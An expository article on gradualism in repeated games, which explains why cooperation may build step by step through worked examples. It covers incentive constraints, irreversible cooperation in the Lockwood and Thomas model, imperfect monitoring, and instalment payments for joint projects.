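# Gradualism in repeated games: how cooperation is built step by step

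## Repeated prisoners' dilemmas and why cooperation might build slowly

In game theory, gradualism is a pattern in which players who could gain by cheating each other begin with little cooperation and increase it over time. *Gradual Cooperation in the Existence of Outside Options* (Furusawa and Kawakami, 2006) gives the examples of credit card companies, which give new customers a low limit and raise it as they pay their bills, and manufacturers, which often place only a small first order with a new supplier. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) adds a professor, new in town, who lets a dentist she doesn't know do something minor before she agrees to major work. Economists want to know when building cooperation gradually is the best that the players can do, and whether it ever brings them to the level of cooperation that would be best for both.

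The plain repeated prisoners' dilemma doesn't explain why cooperation might build slowly, because players who can cooperate at all in that game have no reason to work up to it. Showing why takes some elementary algebra, which will be useful later because most theories of gradualism start from this game and change one thing in it.

### One round, then many

In the prisoners' dilemma each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose that cooperating means doing a favour that costs the giver 1 and is worth 2 to the receiver. The payoffs, with the first player's listed first, are then:

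| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **First player defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the partner does, a player gets 1 more by defecting. So both defect and get nothing, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing just his own.

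Few relationships are all or nothing, however. Furusawa and Kawakami let each player choose a *level of cooperation*, a number between zero and some maximum that measures how much he gives up for the other's benefit in that period. Zero is full defection. A player whose own level is x and whose partner's level is y gets

βy − (β − 1)x, with β greater than 1.

Each unit of cooperation lowers the giver's payoff by β − 1 and raises the partner's by β. When both choose the same level c, each gets c, so the *efficient level*, the one that maximises their joint payoff, is the highest available. The table above shows the case β = 2 with only the levels 0 and 1. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff within the round, so in a single round both still choose zero. The number β measures the temptation to defect, since a player who drops to zero while his partner stays at c gets βc instead of c.

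When players choose from a continuous range of cooperation levels, Furusawa and Kawakami use "gradualism" to mean an outcome in which neither player's level ever falls and at some point it rises.

Repetition matters because players can make their future cooperation depend on how others act now. How much it matters depends on the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on a payoff one period later. A payoff of 1 two periods away is worth δ² today. A low δ can come from a player's circumstances as well as from impatience. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission on firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement, derives δ from the interest rate R. For a firm that faces no risk and can borrow freely, δ = 1/(1 + R). The risk that the relationship will end also lowers the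 effective discount factor. If an outside innovator may drive both firms from the market with probability ρ in every period, the firms behave as though their discount factor were (1 − ρ)δ.

Players must also be able to believe each other's threats. A strategy is a complete plan for how to play after every possible history. A set of strategies is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if no player gains by deviating after any history, including those the strategies would never produce. This rules out threats of punishment that a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

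The simplest threat that passes this test is permanent reversion to defection. Both players keep to an agreed level until one falls short of it, then both choose zero in every later period. The idea goes back to *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971). Friedman used the weaker requirement of Nash equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, but his strategies are also subgame-perfect. A player who expects the other to choose zero in every future period does best by always choosing zero too. In the linear game above, no punishment is harsher, because a player who chooses zero always gets at least zero.

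This threat may still seem doubtful, because after a betrayal both players would gain by forgiving it and starting again. Subgame perfection does not rule out such joint gains, since it requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. Theorists call this the problem of renegotiation.

The game must also have no last round that both players can foresee. If it does, both defect in that round because nothing follows it. Cooperating in the round before then can't earn cooperation in the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin call this the classic example of how a long but finite game can differ from an infinite one, because with a fixed horizon the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoners' dilemma is defection in every period.

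### The incentive constraint

Suppose the two players mean to cooperate at a constant level c for ever. A player who keeps to the plan gets c in every period, which is worth

c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ).

A player who means to cheat may as well drop all the way to zero, since any shortfall sets off the same punishment. He gets βc once and nothing afterwards. The *incentive constraint* is the condition that cheating pays no more than continuing to cooperate:

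βc ≤ c/(1 − δ), or, after dividing by c and rearranging, δ ≥ 1 − 1/β.

With β = 2, the threshold for δ is 0.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth about 1.67c and cheating is worth 2c, so the plan fails. At δ = 0.6, cooperation is worth 2.5c, so the plan works.

The threshold does not depend on the level c. If the players cannot trust each other with the maximum, they cannot trust each other with a hundredth of it, because the lower level shrinks the temptation and the value of the relationship in the same proportion. Changing the stakes, meaning the scale of a period's payoffs, does not move the threshold either, even if every payoff in the game is multiplied or divided by a thousand. This is a problem for the everyday explanation that people start small because they then have little to lose, since they also have proportionally little to gain from future cooperation.

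The result applies to firms as well as to favours. Ivaldi and colleagues analyse two firms that share a market at a high price. Either firm can undercut the other slightly and take the whole profit for one period, but a permanent price war follows. Cheating doubles a firm's profit for that period, so β = 2 and the threshold is again one half, whatever the size of the market. With n firms, the cheating firm takes n times its usual profit, and the threshold becomes 1 − 1/n.

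Above the threshold, the players can go to the maximum in the first period, but slower paths can also be equilibria. With β = 2 and δ = 0.6, for example, the players can start at half the maximum and move to the maximum in the second period, or increase more slowly in many other ways. These slower paths only lower their payoffs in the early periods. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little guidance on which equilibrium the members of an industry will settle on, so we can't rule out that real partners build cooperation slowly out of habit or for want of a better idea. But to explain gradualism, a theory has to describe a game in which the best equilibrium available to the players is gradual, not just one in which a gradual equilibrium exists.

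### Rising levels and rising stakes

The calculation so far covers only constant levels of cooperation. A rising path might do better, because early on the temptation to defect is small and the value of future cooperation is large, as the incentive constraint requires.

When β = 2 and δ = 0.4, constant cooperation fails, and so does raising the level from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1 for ever. A player who cheats in the first period gains an extra 0.25 but loses future cooperation worth about 0.47. In the second period he gains 0.5 and loses about 0.67, so neither player benefits overall from cheating in either period if cooperation would otherwise continue. In the third period, however, cheating gains him 1 and still loses him only 0.67, so he cheats. His partner can foresee this, which removes the reason to cooperate in the second period, and therefore in the first.

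Raising cooperation more gradually does not help. On any path, the extra gain from cheating in period t is (β − 1) times that period's level, and this must not exceed the discounted value of all later levels. Let the ceiling of the path be the smallest number that no level exceeds. Later cooperation is then worth at most δ/(1 − δ) times the ceiling, which is two thirds of the ceiling when δ = 0.4. With β = 2, the gain from cheating equals the current level, so every level must be at most two thirds of the ceiling. Since the ceiling is the smallest number that no level exceeds, this is possible only if it is zero. The argument also covers paths that approach their limit without reaching it, and Furusawa and Kawakami use it in a richer game where players may leave for something better. Letting one player give more than the other does not help either, because adding the two players' constraints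 produces the same inequality for the sum of their levels.

What defeats the rising path is the point at which it flattens out. If the stakes never stop growing, that point never comes. Let all payoffs grow at a rate g per period, so that a payoff of c today becomes (1 + g)c tomorrow. Cooperation is then worth

c + δ(1 + g)c + δ²(1 + g)²c + …,

the same sum as before with δ(1 + g) in the place of δ. The condition becomes δ(1 + g) ≥ 1 − 1/β. (If δ(1 + g) reaches 1 the sum is infinite and the comparison loses its meaning.) Players with δ = 0.4 and β = 2, who could not cooperate at any constant level, can do so if the stakes grow by at least 25 per cent a period. Ivaldi and colleagues obtain this formula for firms in a growing market, where collusion is easier to sustain because today's profits are small beside tomorrow's. They add a practical caution: growing markets also attract new competitors,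 which may undo the effect.

Growth in demand helps firms collude only if it is steady. In the same report, random swings in demand around its average make collusion harder, because firms are most tempted to cheat when demand is high, while the future profits they would lose are only average. Swings of 50 per cent in either direction raise the threshold for collusion between two firms from 0.5 to 0.6.

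Andreoni and colleagues describe much of the earlier work on starting small as arguing that rising stakes make the future more important, which disciplines impatient players. In the plain game, this argument fails if both players know that the stakes will stop growing on a given date, because cooperation then unravels from that date backwards. Yet growth of 25 per cent a period multiplies the stakes more than ninefold in ten periods and about 70,000-fold in fifty. The starting point is also arbitrary. Doubling every payoff on a growing path leaves all the constraints intact, so the argument requires the stakes to keep growing but not to start small.

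### Incomplete cooperation that arrives at once

In the linear game, players whose patience is below the threshold cannot cooperate at all, while those above it can cooperate fully. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that this "knife-edge" belongs to the simplest examples. In general, they expect very impatient players to achieve nothing, very patient ones to achieve the full joint maximum, and those in between to achieve more the more patient they are.

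A second example has this middle range. Let a player with own level x and partner's level y get

y − x²/2.

Small favours are now almost free, and each further unit costs more than the last. When both choose c, each gets c − c²/2, which is greatest at c = 1, so the efficient level is 1. A player may lower his level whenever he likes. One who cheats on a constant level c gets c once and zero afterwards, and the incentive constraint is

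c ≤ (c − c²/2)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to c ≤ 2δ.

The highest constant level the players can sustain is therefore the smaller of 1 and 2δ. The table shows it alongside the linear game where β = 2 and the maximum level is 1.

| Discount factor δ | Highest level, linear game | Highest level, second example | Payoff per period, second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
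| 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Lowering the level helps in this game because the temptation to cheat shrinks faster than the value of the relationship. At level c, a player who cheats saves c²/2 and puts at risk a stream of c − c²/2 per period. Halving the level cuts the saving to a quarter but reduces the stream by at most half. Scaling all payoffs still changes nothing, since the common factor cancels from both sides of the constraint. In the linear game, lowering the level is equivalent to scaling the payoffs, so it doesn't help there.

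At δ = 0.4 the players stop at 0.8, short of the efficient level, and each gets slightly less as a result (0.48 a period instead of 0.5). Cooperation is *incomplete* but not gradual, because the players can go to 0.8 in the first period and no slower path takes them higher. The ceiling argument still applies. Near the top of any path, the temptation is close to that at the ceiling itself, and the future is worth no more than cooperating at the ceiling for ever. Together these again imply a ceiling of at most 2δ. (Levels above 1 do not help, because they increase the temptation and lower the payoff.) Starting at 0.4 and moving to 0.8 a period later would reduce each player's first-period payoff by 0.16 without any later gain.

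Starting modestly does not help in either example because the incentive constraint for a given period depends on that period's level and the levels planned for later, not on what the players did earlier. A modest start eases the first period's constraint, which was not the problem, and leaves every later constraint unchanged. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) uses the same curved payoff in a game where players can never lower their levels. It contrasts this with the reversible game, where players can reach the efficient level exactly and immediately if the discount factor is above a critical value.

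### Schelling's instalments

The advice to break a large bargain into small pieces is older than these models. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross provided that the other does the same. If one pays first, the other is tempted to keep his money, and fear of this may prevent the agreement. Schelling's remedy is to divide the gift into a series of small contributions. Then "each can try the other's good faith for a small price", and neither ever has more than one small contribution at risk. Even if the parties have no further business together, splitting the issue creates what Schelling calls "the equivalence of continuity".

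Dividing the contributions into small pieces is not enough by itself, because the size of the stakes does not matter in the algebra. If the parties know which contribution is the last, neither has a reason to make it, and the plan unravels like any other game with a fixed end. But the contributions in Schelling's passage are also irreversible. Money sent to the Red Cross does not come back, so a party who stops paying cannot undo what he has already given. Lockwood and Thomas suggest that Schelling was perhaps the first to see that such irreversible steps lead to gradualism. Schelling also recommends settling minor issues "for practice" before a major one, so that each side can show that it understands the long-term value of good faith. That advice makes sense only if the sides are unsure of each other at first, whereas the players in the plain game know everything about each other's motives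 from the start.

Later theorists developed these hints and added others. In each case the change to the plain game lets early conduct affect the incentives that players face later on:

- **Irreversibility.** When players can never lower a level once they have reached it, as in Lockwood and Thomas, a cheat can do no worse than stand still and his partner can punish him only by refusing to go further. Each step needs the promise of another step after it.
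- **Hidden types.** In Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999), partners who are unsure of each other's motives begin with little and do more as the relationship continues, since early conduct tells them whom they are dealing with.
- **Incentives that change over time.** Staiger (1995), in *A Theory of Gradual Trade Liberalization*, considers countries whose promises of low tariffs must enforce themselves. Workers with skills specific to the industries that compete with imports make a return to high tariffs more attractive. A first, partial tariff cut moves some of those workers elsewhere, and as their old skills fade, so does part of the temptation.
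- **Freedom to leave.** If a cheat can walk away and find a new partner at once, the threat of permanent defection is empty. Furusawa and Kawakami note that a long relationship then survives only if it is worth more than a fresh one, which requires new partnerships to begin at a low level. The slow start is what a cheat would have to go through again.

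## Cooperation that cannot be taken back

Two hostile countries might both be safer if they destroyed their weapons, but each would most like to keep its own while the other disarms. Lockwood and Thomas give disarmament as an example of cooperation that is hard to reverse, because complex weapons are difficult to rebuild. Other examples are scrapping fishing boats to save an overfished stock and installing expensive equipment to reduce pollution.

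Irreversibility limits the harm a cheat can do, but it also limits how his partner can punish him. Lockwood and Thomas call the threat to withdraw cooperation in the plain game a "stick". When players cannot withdraw cooperation, they have only a "carrot", the promise of further increases, which they can withhold from a partner who cheats.

### The incentive constraint without withdrawal

In their model, both players start at a cooperation level of zero. In each period they choose their levels simultaneously, and neither can go below his previous level. A player at level x whose partner is at level y receives a payoff of π(x, y) for that period. This payoff decreases in x and increases in y, as in any prisoners' dilemma. Let E be the efficient level, the value of c that maximizes π(c, c). Suppose first that both players are always at the same level, cₜ in period t.

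A player who cheats in period t does best to stay at cₜ₋₁ while his partner goes up to cₜ. The harshest punishment is then for the partner never to raise his level again. This threat is credible, because a player who expects the other to stand still has no reason to move himself. Both stay where they are for ever, and the cheat gets π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ) in every period. He therefore keeps to the plan only if

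π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ)/(1 − δ) ≤ π(cₜ, cₜ) + δπ(cₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) + δ²π(cₜ₊₂, cₜ₊₂) + …

When cooperation cannot be taken back, the incentive constraint includes the previous level, cₜ₋₁, on the left side. The higher that level is, the less a player can save by refusing the next step, so early cooperation makes later cooperation easier to sustain. A modest start didn't help in the plain game because the constraint there did not depend on earlier levels.

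If the players reached their final level in some period T, a player who skipped that last step would get a higher payoff in every period from then on and lose nothing, because his partner would have no further increases to withhold. He would therefore skip it. The step before would then be the last, and the same argument would rule it out too, and so on back to the first step, leaving no cooperation at all. Any path with some cooperation must therefore keep rising towards a limit that it never reaches.

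The players can't reach the efficient level either, however patient they are. No later level could give them a higher payoff than E does, so nothing could reward them for the step that took them there.

### How quickly cooperation can rise

Many rising paths satisfy the constraint. On the best of them, meaning the one that gives the players the highest discounted payoff, the constraint holds with equality in every period. To see why, suppose that in period t the players strictly preferred continuing to cheating. They could then raise cₜ a little without making it worthwhile to cheat in that period. Cheating would become less attractive in earlier periods, because more cooperation would lie ahead. It would also become less attractive in period t + 1, because a player who stood still then would be standing still at a higher level. Nothing would change after that. The players would be better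 off, so the original path was not the best one. (Lockwood and Thomas deal separately with the case where cₜ equals cₜ₊₁, which leaves no room to raise it.)

This gives a simple rule for the size of each step. In period t a player is indifferent between stopping and going on. He will be indifferent again in period t + 1, so going on is worth exactly as much to him as taking today's step and stopping tomorrow. If he stops today, he gets π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ) for ever. If he stops tomorrow, he gets π(cₜ, cₜ) today and π(cₜ, cₜ₊₁) in every later period. Setting the two values equal and rearranging gives

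π(cₜ₋₁, cₜ) − π(cₜ, cₜ) = δ[π(cₜ, cₜ₊₁) − π(cₜ, cₜ)].

The left side is what a player saves per period by skipping today's step. The right side is what his partner's next step is worth to him, discounted because it comes a period later. Each step is therefore just large enough to make the previous step worth taking.

The equation determines every level once the players have chosen the first. If they start too high, later steps have to be so large that the path eventually passes E, which no equilibrium path can do. The best path starts at the highest first level from which cooperation still converges to a limit. Lockwood and Thomas prove that this path is at least as high as every other symmetric equilibrium path in every period, so players don't have to choose between a fast start and a high finish.

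Take again the payoff y − x²/2, for which the efficient level is 1. The rule becomes

cₜ₊₁ − cₜ = (cₜ² − cₜ₋₁²)/2δ.

Adding up all the steps from the first period onwards turns this into cₜ₊₁ = c₁ + cₜ²/2δ. With δ = 0.8 it is

cₜ₊₁ = c₁ + cₜ²/1.6.

If the path has a limit c, then c = c₁ + c²/1.6. This equation has a solution only if c₁ is at most 0.4, so the best path starts at 0.4. It then rises to 0.5, 0.556, 0.593 and so on towards 0.8. Lockwood and Thomas simulate paths that start slightly off 0.4. A path that starts at 0.399 settles at 0.76. One that starts at 0.4001 passes 0.8 after about two hundred periods, then passes the efficient level and keeps growing, which rules out this start.

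The first-period constraint also determines the value of the whole path. Because it holds with equality, continuing is worth the same to a player as staying at zero forever while the partner remains at 0.4. The average discounted payoff, which is the constant payoff per period worth as much as the actual stream, is therefore 0.4. If players with this discount factor could lower their levels, they would get the best possible payoff, 0.5, from the first period.

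Most of this loss comes from delay. If the players could start at 0.8 and stay there, each would get 0.48 per period, so stopping short of the efficient level accounts for only 0.02 of the shortfall. The slow climb accounts for the other 0.08.

### Why the path stops short

The limit of 0.8 in this example is equal to the discount factor, and this comes from a more general result. Let γ(c) be the cost to a player of a small increase in his own level, divided by the benefit to him of an equal increase in his partner's, when both are at c. In terms of derivatives,

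γ(c) = −π₁(c, c)/π₂(c, c),

where π₁ is the slope of the payoff in the player's own level and π₂ its slope in the partner's. If payoffs are smooth, γ equals 1 at the efficient level, since the cost and benefit of a further joint increase just balance there.

Close to the limit of the path the steps are very small, and the rule for their size says that each is approximately γ/δ times the one before. If γ were greater than δ at the limit, the steps would grow, and the path couldn't settle there. If γ were less than δ, the steps would shrink so fast that the players could start a little higher and still reach a limit, so the path would not be the best one. The limit of the best path must therefore satisfy

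γ(c) = δ.

Since δ is less than 1 and γ is 1 at the efficient level, the players always stop short of that level. With the payoff y − x²/2, a small increase in a player's own action at level c lowers their payoff by c per unit, and a small increase in the other player's action raises it by 1 per unit, so γ(c) = c and the limit is δ.

The economic reason is that, as players approach the efficient level, the gain from moving together shrinks much faster than the temptation to let the other player move alone. If both move from 0.99 to 1 in the example, each gains 0.00005 per period. A player who stays at 0.99 while his partner moves saves almost 0.01 per period, about two hundred times as much. Halving the distance to the efficient level cuts the gain to a quarter but the temptation only to about a half. Economists call the gain second-order and the temptation first-order.

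The gap is wider for less patient players. With δ = 0.4, their levels start at 0.2 and rise only towards 0.4, giving an average payoff of 0.2 per period. If they could lower their levels, they would average 0.48.

The cost of cooperating often comes all at once instead of in every period, as when a firm pays to scrap a machine. This makes little difference to the analysis, because a single payment of α is equivalent to paying α(1 − δ) in every period forever. Lockwood and Thomas can therefore turn such cases into their original model by including this per-period charge in the payoffs.

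In the 1999 version of their paper, Lockwood and Thomas use this method to study two firms with too much capacity. Demand falls once and for all, by no more than a quarter, and both firms would profit from scrapping some capacity to hold the price up. Neither can replace what it scraps, so the amount scrapped is an irreversible level of cooperation. Let M be the highest price any customer would pay, minus the cost per period of keeping a unit of capacity, plus what a firm saves per period by putting off the cost of scrapping it. Joint profit is greatest when each firm keeps M/4 units. On the best equilibrium path, each firm's capacity falls gradually but never below M/(3 + δ). With δ = 0.8 the firms end up with about 5 per cent too much capacity, and with δ = 0.5 about 14 per cent. (Their customers, who pay less as a result, have no reason to complain.)

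In the 1999 version, Lockwood and Thomas also suggest that irreversibility might explain why governments cut tariffs gradually in trade negotiations. By 2002 they had changed their minds, because a government can always raise a tariff again.

### Linear payoffs

The argument that the players stop short of the efficient level depends on smooth payoffs. In what Lockwood and Thomas call the "linear kinked" case, each unit of cooperation has the same cost and the same benefit up to the efficient level, so the gain from moving together does not shrink as the players approach that level. Beyond it, further cooperation brings no benefit. The same analysis applies to the linear game with payoff βy − (β − 1)x and a maximum level, which takes the place of E.

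For that payoff, γ is (β − 1)/β at every level. Each step on the best path is exactly a times the one before, where

a = (β − 1)/(δβ).

If a is less than 1, the steps shrink and the best path is

cₜ = (1 − aᵗ)E.

This gets arbitrarily close to the efficient level but never reaches it. If a is 1 or more, the steps never shrink and any path that started would eventually pass E, so no cooperation is possible.

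The condition a < 1 is equivalent to δ > 1 − 1/β, which is the threshold from the plain game, apart from the borderline case. So irreversibility doesn't help players who are too impatient to cooperate when they can withdraw, and it slows down those who are patient enough. The table compares the best paths in the linear game (with β = 2) and in the curved example, both with δ = 0.8 and an efficient level of 1.

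| | Payoff y − x²/2 | Linear payoff, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level in period 1 | 0.400 | 0.375 |
| Period 2 | 0.500 | 0.609 |
| Period 3 | 0.556 | 0.756 |
| Period 5 | 0.620 | 0.905 |
| Period 10 | 0.689 | 0.991 |
| Period 100 | 0.785 | just under 1 |
| Limit | 0.8 | 1 |
| Average payoff | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Best possible payoff | 0.5 | 1 |

The linear case gives a version of Schelling's plan for donations to the Red Cross that does not unravel. Suppose that each donor values every dollar either of them gives at two thirds of a dollar. Neither would give anything alone, but both gain if both give. With δ = 0.8, as in the last column, each gives $375,000 in the first period, $234,375 in the second, about $146,000 in the third and less each time after that. There is no last payment, and neither donor ever quite completes his million. Instalments allow the donors to cooperate even though they can't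 get their money back. If they could, each could give his whole million at once, because he could threaten to withdraw it if the other did not pay.

### How far patience helps

On a rising path the best periods come last, so a higher discount factor δ makes continuing more attractive. Any equilibrium path for one discount factor is therefore also an equilibrium for every higher one, and raising δ never lowers the best path in any period. Lockwood and Thomas show that in the smooth and linear kinked cases, both the limit of the path and the average payoff approach their efficient values as δ approaches 1. In the curved example, the average payoff is δ/2 and the best possible is 1/2. In the linear game with β = 2, the average payoff is 2 − 1/δ and the best possible is 1.

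The discount factor is also closer to 1 when periods are shorter. If players can take a step every week instead of every year, each has less time to profit from a partner's step before he must respond with his own. Shorter periods thus reduce the loss from gradualism even if the players are no more patient.

Even very patient players can fall well short of the efficient payoff. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which a player's own level x costs him x/2, and his partner's level y is worth y to him as long as it is below 1. Once y reaches 1, it is worth 2. If both players went to 1, each would get 1.5 per period. But 1 is the efficient level, and the argument against reaching it still applies. A player who stopped just short of 1 while his partner completed the last step would get the whole jump in value and save part of the cost, and his partner would have nothing left to withhold. So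 both stay below 1 forever, and as δ approaches 1, their average payoffs approach 0.5, a third of the efficient payoff.

If the players in this example could lower their levels, they could go to 1 immediately with a discount factor as low as 0.25. A player who cheated would get 2 once and nothing afterwards, which at that discount factor is worth the same as 1.5 in every period. The example depends on each player benefiting only from the other's level, so that nobody gains by completing his own part.

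### Taking turns and taking some back

Countries or firms may act at different times and take steps of different sizes. In the linear game, Lockwood and Thomas find that no uneven path gives the players a higher joint payoff than the best even path, though moderately uneven paths can match it. When both players' constraints hold with equality, each player's step is *a* times the other's previous step, so a large step by one calls for a large response from the other a period later.

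Players who take turns can't do better than players who move together. Every equilibrium with alternating moves is also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because a player never wants to raise his level in a period when the plan does not require it. To measure the loss, Lockwood and Thomas consider a path on which the player whose turn it is in period t moves to cₜ, the level both would have reached in the simultaneous game. With β = 2 and δ = 0.8, the second player to move averages 0.75, the same as each would get by moving together, while the first averages only 0.6 because he spends a period at 0.375 with nothing in return. This loss disappears as δ approaches 1.

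The assumption that players can never lower their levels is more restrictive. In the 1999 version, Lockwood and Thomas let a player reduce his level each period to as little as a fraction ρ of his previous level. If ρ is 1, cooperation is irreversible, and if ρ is 0, the game is an ordinary repeated game. When ρ is slightly below 1, a player can gain more by cheating, because he can reduce his own level as well as refuse to raise it. He can also lose more, because his partner can respond by reducing his own level in every later period.

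Lockwood and Thomas prove that the second effect is stronger when ρ is close enough to 1. In the smooth case they study, γ is less than δ everywhere on the best path. The cheat therefore loses more when his partner withdraws a unit of cooperation a period later than he gains by withdrawing a unit now. The option to retreat supports cooperation even though neither player uses it in equilibrium. With smooth payoffs, it raises both the limit of the path and the players' payoffs. In the linear game, players patient enough to cooperate at all reach the efficient level after a finite number of periods whenever ρ is less than 1.

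Gradualism may then disappear. Suppose the players in the linear game go straight to the maximum of 1. A cheat who stays at zero gets β from his partner in the first period, then ρβ, ρ²β and so on as the partner retreats. This stream is worth β/(1 − δρ), while cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − δ). With β = 2 and δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth at least as much as cheating if ρ is 0.75 or less. So if each player can take back a quarter of his cooperation per period, the two can start at full cooperation.

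With a higher discount factor, players need less reversibility to reach the efficient level at once. Lockwood and Thomas state the general result that sufficiently patient players can do so with any positive degree of reversibility. At a fixed discount factor, however, the path stays gradual if the degree of reversibility is very small.

In this model, disarmament steps that are hard to reverse make agreement slower and may leave it incomplete, because each side needs some way to respond if the other stops. Negotiators might prefer such steps so that neither side can rearm in secret, but the model leaves out that risk because it assumes each side sees exactly what the other has done.

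### When players cannot see each other's steps clearly

Guéron (2015) drops that assumption in *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring*, which studies a game of the same kind. Two players decide how much to contribute to a public project and can never reduce their contributions. Guéron adds a small amount of smooth random noise to what they observe of each other's actions. However small the noise is, cooperation becomes impossible and neither player ever contributes anything.

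The gradual path may be so fragile partly because its later steps are very small. In the curved example with δ = 0.8, the players increase their level by 0.1 in the second period but by only about 0.00014 in the 101st. An observer with even slightly imperfect information would find it hard to tell whether a player had taken a step that small. The early steps are much easier to see, but the players' incentive to take them depends on the later ones.

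Guéron's result is a serious problem for gradualism as an explanation of real disarmament or conservation agreements. Inspectors make mistakes, so a theory in which cooperation requires perfect monitoring can't explain much of what we observe. The result also means that assuming perfect monitoring is a poor approximation when monitoring is nearly perfect in this game, because even the smallest imperfection changes the prediction from gradual cooperation to no cooperation.

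*Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory test of the effects of irreversibility and imperfect monitoring. Pairs of subjects played a repeated public goods game, in which each could contribute to a project that benefited both. Irreversibility reduced contributions in the earlier periods, as one would expect if players who can't withdraw have to build cooperation slowly. This is only limited support for the theory, since people might also hesitate simply because they can't undo a mistake.

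Irreversibility also made outcomes more unequal. When one player contributed more than the other at first, the gap lasted. This problem doesn't arise on the symmetric paths that Lockwood and Thomas concentrate on, because neither player ever contributes more than the other. In practice, two strangers may well choose different first contributions, and the more generous one can't lower his to match his partner's.

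Imperfect monitoring, by contrast, made it harder for subjects to cooperate on condition that their partner did the same. Lee and colleagues describe a persistent reduction in the pair's contributions, but not the complete collapse in Guéron's theorem. They could account for the effects of both changes with a statistical model that sorts subjects into behavioural types, including "conditional cooperators", who contribute if others do. Such people may keep contributing where the purely self-interested players of the theory would stop.

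## Paying for a joint project in instalments

Churches, universities and public radio stations often raise money in drives that last for months, and donors can usually see how much has come in so far. Contributions are sunk, meaning that donors can't get them back, so each donor's total is a level of cooperation that never falls. Economists call this a *dynamic contribution game*, in which players contribute over many periods to a project that benefits them all.

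The theory of irreversible steps applies to these games, but the outcome also depends on how much an unfinished project is worth. For example, half a library is still useful, unlike half a bridge.

### Taking turns to pay for a bridge

Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, study two partners who take turns contributing to a project that is worth nothing until it is complete. The game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium path, along which the partners may fail to complete projects that would benefit them both.

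Suppose a finished bridge is worth 100 to each partner and the discount factor δ is 0.9. When little remains to pay, the partner whose turn it is can finish the bridge now or let the other finish it a period later. Waiting is worth 90 to him, so he makes the last payment only if it is 10 or less.

If more than 10 remains to be paid, a player can pay enough to bring the remainder down to 10, and his partner will then finish. This is worth 90 minus his payment. If he pays nothing, his partner will bring the remainder down to 10 instead and leave him to finish two periods from now, which is worth 0.81 × (100 − 10), or 72.9. He therefore pays at most 17.1. The same reasoning limits the previous payment to about 13.9 and the one before it to about 11.2. Each earlier limit is 0.81 times the limit on the next payment.

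However many payments the partners make, these limits never add up to more than 100. For a bridge worth V to each partner, the last payment is at most (1 − δ)V, the one before it is at most δ(1 − δ²)V, and the limit on each earlier payment is δ² times the limit on the next. As the number of payments grows, the sum of these limits approaches V, whatever the discount factor. So if the bridge costs 150, neither partner ever pays anything, although it is worth 200 to the two of them together. Lockwood and Thomas similarly summarise the result by saying that nobody contributes if neither partner would want to complete the project alone.

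Admati and Perry assume that a partner's cost rises more than proportionally with the amount he pays in one period. The limits then apply to what each payment costs him, not to the money it brings in. The partners can raise more than they could if costs were proportional, because small payments cost less per unit of money raised, but some worthwhile projects still fail. Matthews (2011), in *Achievable Outcomes of Dynamic Contribution Games*, points out that such costs are also a reason, unrelated to incentives, to pay little by little, since even someone building the bridge alone would spread out his payments.

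The partners can avoid the problem by changing when the money is due. In what Admati and Perry call a "subscription game", each partner pledges money but pays only if the pledges cover the whole cost. The outcome is then efficient. (Some crowdfunding sites work in this way.)

The failure also depends on the partners valuing the bridge equally. Suppose that costs are proportional and the bridge costs 150, but it is worth 90 to one partner and 100 to the other. Matthews reports a 2003 result by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel that this kind of game has a unique equilibrium if the partners are patient enough. When the partner with the lower value moves first, he pays 50 and the other then pays the remaining 100, so she gains nothing from the bridge. He can wait her out because she loses more from each period of delay.

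### Paying at the same time

In Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews's *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000), players contribute at the same time, and even an unfinished project has some value. Each unit contributed is worth λ to every player until the total reaches a target. Completing the project may also bring each player a bonus, b. With two players, λ lies between 0.5 and 1, so a unit costs the contributor more than it is worth to him, but less than it is worth to the two players combined.

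Without a bonus, and with no final period, Lockwood and Thomas show that this is a game of irreversible cooperation with linear payoffs. Let x be what a player has paid so far and y what his partner has paid. A single payment of one unit again counts as 1 − δ in every period, and the benefit λ likewise arrives as (1 − δ)λ per period. The player's payoff in each period is therefore

(1 − δ)[λ(x + y) − x] = (1 − δ)[λy − (1 − λ)x].

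Each unit costs the giver a net 1 − λ and gives his partner λ, so γ is (1 − λ)/λ at every level and the earlier results for linear payoffs apply. This ratio is the critical discount factor. When the discount factor δ is above it, each instalment on the best symmetric path is (1 − λ)/(δλ) times the previous one.

Suppose that λ = 0.6 and δ = 0.9. The critical discount factor is 0.667, so the players are patient enough, and each instalment is about 74 per cent of the one before. If each player's share of the project is $100,000, they pay as follows:

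| Period | Instalment | Share paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,926 | 26% |
| 2 | $19,204 | 45% |
| 3 | $14,225 | 59% |
| 4 | $10,537 | 70% |
| 5 | $7,805 | 78% |

After ten periods they have paid 95 per cent. Each gains about $15,600 in present value, compared with $20,000 if both could pay everything at once.

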